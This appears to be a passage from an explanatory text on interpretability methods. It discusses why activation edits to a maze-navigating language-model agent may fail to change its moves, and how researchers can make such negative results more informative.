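The spatial ID experiments had three advantages over those in the grid world. The models answered immediately, so they had written no reasoning that could contradict the edit. The researchers had already used patching to find where the information passes from the picture to the object words, and they edited it there. They also changed the same quantity they had measured.

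The grid-world agent can also draw on the grid in the prompt and on everything it has written. Okcu and colleagues' largest activation edit covered twelve tokens, less than 1% of a median trace in the maze, so most of these sources were still intact. Li and colleagues' Othello edits had to overcome the same problem. Other components may also compensate. Makelov and colleagues point to work showing that parts of a model normally inactive on a task can take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

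A failed edit is more informative if the same method has worked on another fact in the same model, and if a new probe confirms that the edit changed its target. Researchers can also remove other sources of the information, for example by blocking attention to the grid and masking any coordinates in the reasoning. If the move then changes, the model was using one of those sources. If it stays the same, the remaining hidden states or text must still carry enough information to choose it.

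An agent that navigates a maze well must have used its position at some point, either to choose the move directly or to write the reasoning that led to it. If erasing the position from the last few tokens doesn't hurt its performance, the agent did not depend on that copy then, but it may have used the same information a thousand tokens earlier.
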